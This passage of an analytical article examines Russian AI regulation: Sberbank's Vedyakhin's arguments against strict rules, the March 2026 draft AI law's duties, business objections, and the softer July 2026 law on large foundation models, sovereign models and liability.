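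Under binding law, the answer depends on what the law says. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties would not cover this loan, since the borrower is a company. Even where those duties apply, a fine does not compensate the applicant, who would have to seek compensation under other laws. A law written for agents could go further by presuming the lender at fault unless it proved otherwise, or by making the lender and the developer share the cost of compensation. Sberbank is both lender and developer in its own lending, but a small bank that rented an agent from Sberbank could spend years disputing which of them was at fault.

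### Was he asking for more law?

If V Gorode N paraphrased him fairly, Vedyakhin wanted controls, explainable decisions and legal norms to develop alongside the technology. He was asking for law that makes AI agents usable, which is compatible with his dislike of bans and heavy obligations.

Parliament could reduce companies' fear of liability by making clear who pays for losses or by exempting companies from paying. Clarity would help borrowers, but an exemption would leave them with the loss. Vedyakhin's published remarks do not show which he would prefer. Sberbank has a large stake, since he told Kommersant in December 2026 that its analysts estimate AI agents could save between 12 trillion and more than 40 trillion roubles in labour costs.

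Another of his Shanghai remarks, taken literally, describes something the Code forbids. He said the real challenge of the coming years was to move from AI that helps make a decision to AI that "makes the decision and answers for the result", in exactly the fields where errors have serious consequences. An agent has no money to compensate anyone, so he probably meant that it should be reliable enough to act alone, but his wording would be unsuitable for a statute.

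His 2026 remarks are easier to reconcile with his 2024 comment that mistakes are "not something terrible" if that comment was about how Russia treats developers. He can consistently want leniency for laboratory experiments, because a failed one may do its author no harm, and clear law for agents that act in the real world, where a failed loan costs somebody money.

Still, the later remarks weaken the earlier argument. In 2024 Vedyakhin presented the absence of punishment as Russia's advantage. By 2026 he was saying that fear held companies back from using AI agents, even though Russia had left AI mostly to voluntary codes. Companies that cause harm can still face claims under ordinary law, and with few AI rules, they were unsure how courts would apply that law to a decision no person made. Agents may also be rare because many companies do not yet find them good enough.

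In November 2026 Putin proposed liability insurance for both the developer of an AI system and the service that uses it, Kommersant reported. The next day Vedomosti wrote that the economy ministry had proposed rules for deals made by AI agents, and that the government had not yet decided who would pay for damage the agents cause. Sberbank already uses AI to help it issue loans. By mid-November it had issued about 8 trillion roubles of such loans to medium-sized and large companies, according to Argumenty i Fakty.

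## Has Russia taken the course he recommends?

Russia has largely taken the course he recommends. In March 2026 its digital development ministry published a draft AI law with many of the binding duties that Vedyakhin had warned against. The law that Vladimir Putin signed in July contains few of them. But it lets the government reserve parts of the economy for Russian AI models, and some of the dropped duties may return in later laws.

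### The national AI strategy

Putin approved the strategy by decree on 10 October 2019 and amended much of it on 15 February 2024. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025) describe the changes in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*. All three work at Sberbank, and Andrey Neznamov chairs the AI Ethics Code's commission, so their account is partly an insider's.

The 2019 text named nine areas for regulation and the 2024 text names 28, though by their account the aims are largely to give developers more room. Officials are supposed to open up more data, chiefly by stripping identifying details from personal and health records. They should also lift unjustified limits on large language models and, by 2030, remove excessive administrative barriers. The revised strategy also calls for better rules on ethics at home and for promoting Russian ethical standards abroad.

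It also calls for a comprehensive system of law for the safe use of AI and clear boundaries to developers' responsibility. Those boundaries could establish who must compensate people harmed by an AI system, or they could protect the developer from having to pay.

The revision adds one obligation that a seller of AI would welcome. Companies must introduce AI if they want certain subsidies.

Experimental legal regimes were central to a separate government policy paper of 2020, which expired at the end of 2024. Officials had carried out more than half of its provisions by then. Neznamov and colleagues count 16 regimes, most of them in transport and health. An industry association, apparently the AI Alliance, has drafted the paper's replacement. Parliament's upper house and the digital development ministry have discussed the draft, but the article does not indicate how much of it they accepted.

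### What Sberbank's researchers mean by a hybrid

Neznamov and colleagues call the Russian model a hybrid of statutory, ethical and technical regulation. The ethical part is the voluntary Code. The technical part includes a programme of 131 planned standards and a voluntary certification scheme.

Russia has more AI legislation than Vedyakhin's interviews suggest. Medical AI software needs state registration. Since 2023, online services that recommend content have had to disclose that they do so, publish a description of the technology and avoid methods that violate people's rights. A law of August 2024 allows the digital development ministry to require companies to anonymise personal data and upload it to a state system.

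This position is less absolute than a simple preference for soft law or Vedyakhin's warning about bans. His colleagues describe a country that already has binding rules for particular uses of AI, and they do not argue that these rules have held it back. They do oppose copying the EU's single, universal AI law. But "hybrid" is a loose word that also fits the EU's system, and the balance a country strikes between binding rules and soft law matters more.

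They also cite a survey in which 35% of Russian AI developers saw regulation as a major obstacle to progress in 2021, but only 22% did by 2023, two years before they wrote. Vedyakhin could fairly take the drop as evidence in favor of Russia's permissive rules. But nearly four in five developers in 2023 did not see regulation as a major obstacle.

### The March draft

The ministry held a public consultation on its draft from 18 March to 15 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on supporting the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2026). The draft covered developers of AI models, operators of AI systems, and owners and users of AI services. Its requirements increased with the risk of harm, and it exempted defence and state security.

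BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, sets out the duties in detail. Under them, the developer of the bank's credit-scoring model would have had to remove features that could lead to discrimination, document how the model works and simulate its risks. The operator would have had to test it for unlawful uses, keep a record of incidents and suspend it if it threatened people's lives, health or property.

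A refused applicant could have demanded an explanation and a review by a human. In cases the government chose, the bank would also have had to keep a way to serve customers without AI. BGP Litigation warned that this would be expensive for companies that had already cut the staff who used to do the work, and named banking among the sectors affected.

The draft would also have made developers, operators and service owners liable for harm from flaws that they could have found with reasonable care, unless they had taken steps to prevent it. An operator that paid compensation could have recovered the money from a developer at fault. Officials could have carried out unscheduled inspections and issued binding orders, although the draft left specific penalties to other laws.

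BGP Litigation calls this "soft" regulation because the draft set a general framework and left the details for later. By the definition used here, the draft proposed strict rules, since it imposed duties and provided for enforcement.

### Who objected, and to what

Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that companies said the draft would raise the cost of AI, slow product launches and drive development to other countries. Vedyakhin makes almost the same argument. But the provisions that drew the most objections concerned "sovereign" and "national" models, two official categories that would receive state support, and had little to do with discrimination or refused borrowers. The draft required every stage of such a model's development to be carried out in Russia by Russian citizens and companies, using datasets compiled there. Companies replied that no Russian model qualified,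 because all used foreign components and open datasets.

Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (25 May 2026) quotes three bankers who made a broader case against strict rules at a banking congress. Elvira Nabiullina, governor of the central bank, said that if Russia began to restrict AI in detail now, "everything will just come to a standstill here". She wanted the law to define general concepts and stimulate Russian models. Andrei Kostin, head of the state bank VTB, asked for "maximally liberal legislation". Vladimir Verkhoshinsky, chief executive of Alfa Bank, thought regulation was unnecessary and impossible at this stage.

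Nabiullina is Vedyakhin's most credible supporter because she shares his fear even though she supervises Sberbank and earns nothing from its language models. Kostin and Verkhoshinsky compete with Sberbank, so the view is not limited to one company, but their banks would have had to comply with the same duties. None of the three offered evidence that rules of this kind had stopped AI elsewhere. Verkhoshinsky also went further than Vedyakhin, who wants some legal framework for AI agents.

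The presidential council on civil legislation raised separate legal objections, finding that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, according to *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an update by the law firm Denuo.

The government had begun making concessions before Interfax published the bankers' remarks. On 21 May, National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the government had revised the most controversial provisions after businesses objected, and that developers could now train models on any available data. By 22 June, Meduza reported, the bill had shrunk from 21 articles to 13 and had a new title that referred to supporting AI instead of regulating it.

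It is unknown how much of this was Vedyakhin's doing. He said the AI Alliance played an important role in drafting the bill, but he did not identify any clause that it wrote or removed. Accounts of the changes attribute them to business in general. No public comment by him on the March duties or the content of the final law has been found.

### What the final law requires

The bill reached parliament on 25 June. The State Duma, the lower house, passed it on 8 July, and Putin signed it on 26 July. Its first provisions came into force on 1 September 2026, and most of the practical ones follow on 1 March 2027.

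The law defines AI in general but regulates only large foundation models, such as GigaChat, YandexGPT and ChatGPT. These have at least a billion parameters, can handle many different tasks and serve as a basis for other software. Denuo's lawyers read the law as excluding traditional machine learning and narrow algorithms, so it would not cover a specialised credit-scoring model.

| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Law of July 2026 |
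|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI models, systems and services in general | Large foundation models |
| Discrimination | Developers must remove features that could cause it | No such duty |
| Decisions made without a human | Right to an explanation and a human review | No such right |
| Liability for harm | Divided among developers, operators, service owners and users | Left to existing law |
| Labels on AI-made audio and video | Compulsory, unless the parties agree otherwise | Optional, but platforms with over 500,000 daily users must make labelling possible |
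| State control | Unscheduled inspections and binding orders | Approval of sovereign and national models |
| Training data for sovereign and national models | Datasets compiled in Russia by Russians | No such limit, and an exemption from copyright |

The Ministry of Digital Development removed the users' rights from the bill on 25 June, the day the bill reached parliament, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development excluded user right provisions from Bill* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development excluded design requirement provisions from Bill* (2026) gives the same date for the removal of the operators' testing duties.

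Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that developers of sovereign and national models must still take security measures, set rules for the model's operation and keep technical documentation. Anyone who provides a large model must tell users who owns the rights to what they create with it. These rules are binding but light compared with the EU's. The law's copyright exemption lets developers of sovereign and national models train them on works that they obtained lawfully or that are openly available. Personal data law still applies to this material.

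The law also gives these developers a say in the soft law that governs them. According to another law firm's analysis, Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), the support measures include the chance to help write ethical rules for AI and propose changes to state policy, both of which Sberbank and the Alliance already do.

The refused borrower's main protection now is an older strict rule. BGP Litigation notes that under Russia's 2006 personal-data law, a company needs a person's written consent to make a decision affecting their rights purely by automated processing. The firm considers such consent almost impossible to obtain where AI is involved. A bank may find it easier, since its customers sign papers anyway, and Sberbank's automatic loans presumably depend on this consent. The March draft was weaker on this point than the existing law, because it only required companies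 to notify people and let them appeal.

The deletions also left Vedyakhin's complaint about fear of liability unresolved. V Gorode N published that complaint twelve days after the Duma passed the law. The March draft had included provisions on who would be liable. Businesses may have had good reasons to dislike them, but Russian companies now have no special rule on liability.

### Does the law contain no prohibitions?

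Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister, told Vesti on 24 September 2026 that the law "does not introduce any prohibitions". He was right if he meant that it does not ban any use of AI or any product. It has no equivalent of the EU's ban on social scoring, and the June revision had dropped the provisions that would have let the government ban foreign models outright.

But in the same remark he welcomed the power to require that certain sectors use only Russian models, which would ban every other model from those sectors. The government receives this power on 1 March 2027. The explanatory note mainly discusses sensitive areas such as state information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* that the eventual list may be broader and force companies to abandon foreign models. Systems that already contain a large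 model on 1 March 2027 have until September 2032 to comply if they keep and process their data in Russia.

To qualify as sovereign or national, a model must come from a developer in which the Russian state or Russian citizens control more than half of the votes. It must process requests in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. The government must also confirm that the model complies with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values", but the procedure for this has not yet been written. A sovereign model must be entirely the developer's own work, while a national model may contain foreign components under an open licence, so a product built on China's DeepSeek could qualify as national.

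Sberbank is well placed because the state's narrow majority stake meets the ownership test. In June, an unnamed industry source told the business outlet RBC that Sberbank's model met the criteria for a sovereign model and Yandex's met those for a national one, Meduza reported. If the source is right, the revision lets Sberbank obtain a status that no company could obtain before. This doesn't show that Sberbank arranged the revision, since Yandex benefits too and many companies had complained. But if the government reserves a sector only for sovereign models, Sberbank may have very little competition there.

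Vedyakhin's case against bans ought to apply to this ban too. Many Russian services run on open foreign models, and their developers would lose the freedom to experiment with them in a reserved sector. He has conceded that a sovereign model would at first lag behind its leading rivals, so a hospital or ministry confined to one might get worse AI. A state that depends on American or Chinese models for its tax records takes a real risk, which is a reasonable security argument for the ban. But anyone who makes that argument accepts that some bans do more good than harm.

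### The critics, and the rules still to come

In early July the software entrepreneur Natalya Kasperskaya, a co-founder of the security company Kaspersky Lab, criticised the softer, revised bill. BFM.ru's *Касперская раскритиковала доработанный законопроект об ИИ* (2026) summarises the critics' case that the bill failed to protect citizens' rights, left key terms unexplained and might entrench the largest companies. Some people in the industry accepted that parts of the bill were questionable but still preferred it to the earlier version.

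The complaint about citizens' rights is hard to rebut because of what the ministry removed. Whether the worry about the largest companies proves justified depends on how the government uses its powers. Firm.One's lawyers advise developers of large models to check whether they count as dominant under competition law, since state support and reserved sectors would add to the advantage of companies that already have money, computing power and data.

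On the day the Duma passed the law, Anatoly Aksakov, head of its financial market committee, said the law needed further work, Vedomosti reported. Much of that work falls to ministries, which must write the approval procedure for sovereign and national models, the list of reserved sectors and the terms of state support. RBC's *Свобода или регулирование* (2026) reported in September that the law did not yet restrict developers but that experts saw possible barriers for companies.

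A different bill could create such a barrier. It would amend the law on foreign investment to make developing, introducing or selling AI a strategic activity. Firm.One warns that foreign investors might then need government approval for deals with companies that merely use AI in their products. Because Russia is short of money and chips, this could do more damage than requiring companies to document their models.

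The March draft may not be gone for good, either. In mid-July, after the Duma had passed the softened law, Firm.One still cited the original draft as an example of federal laws in progress. Regions.ru's *Нейросети в медицине и банках* (2026) reports that Artem Sheikin, a senior member of the upper house's committee on constitutional legislation, said in October that creators, manufacturers and users would share liability for AI's mistakes in fields such as medicine and banking. The ministry proposed something close to this in March.
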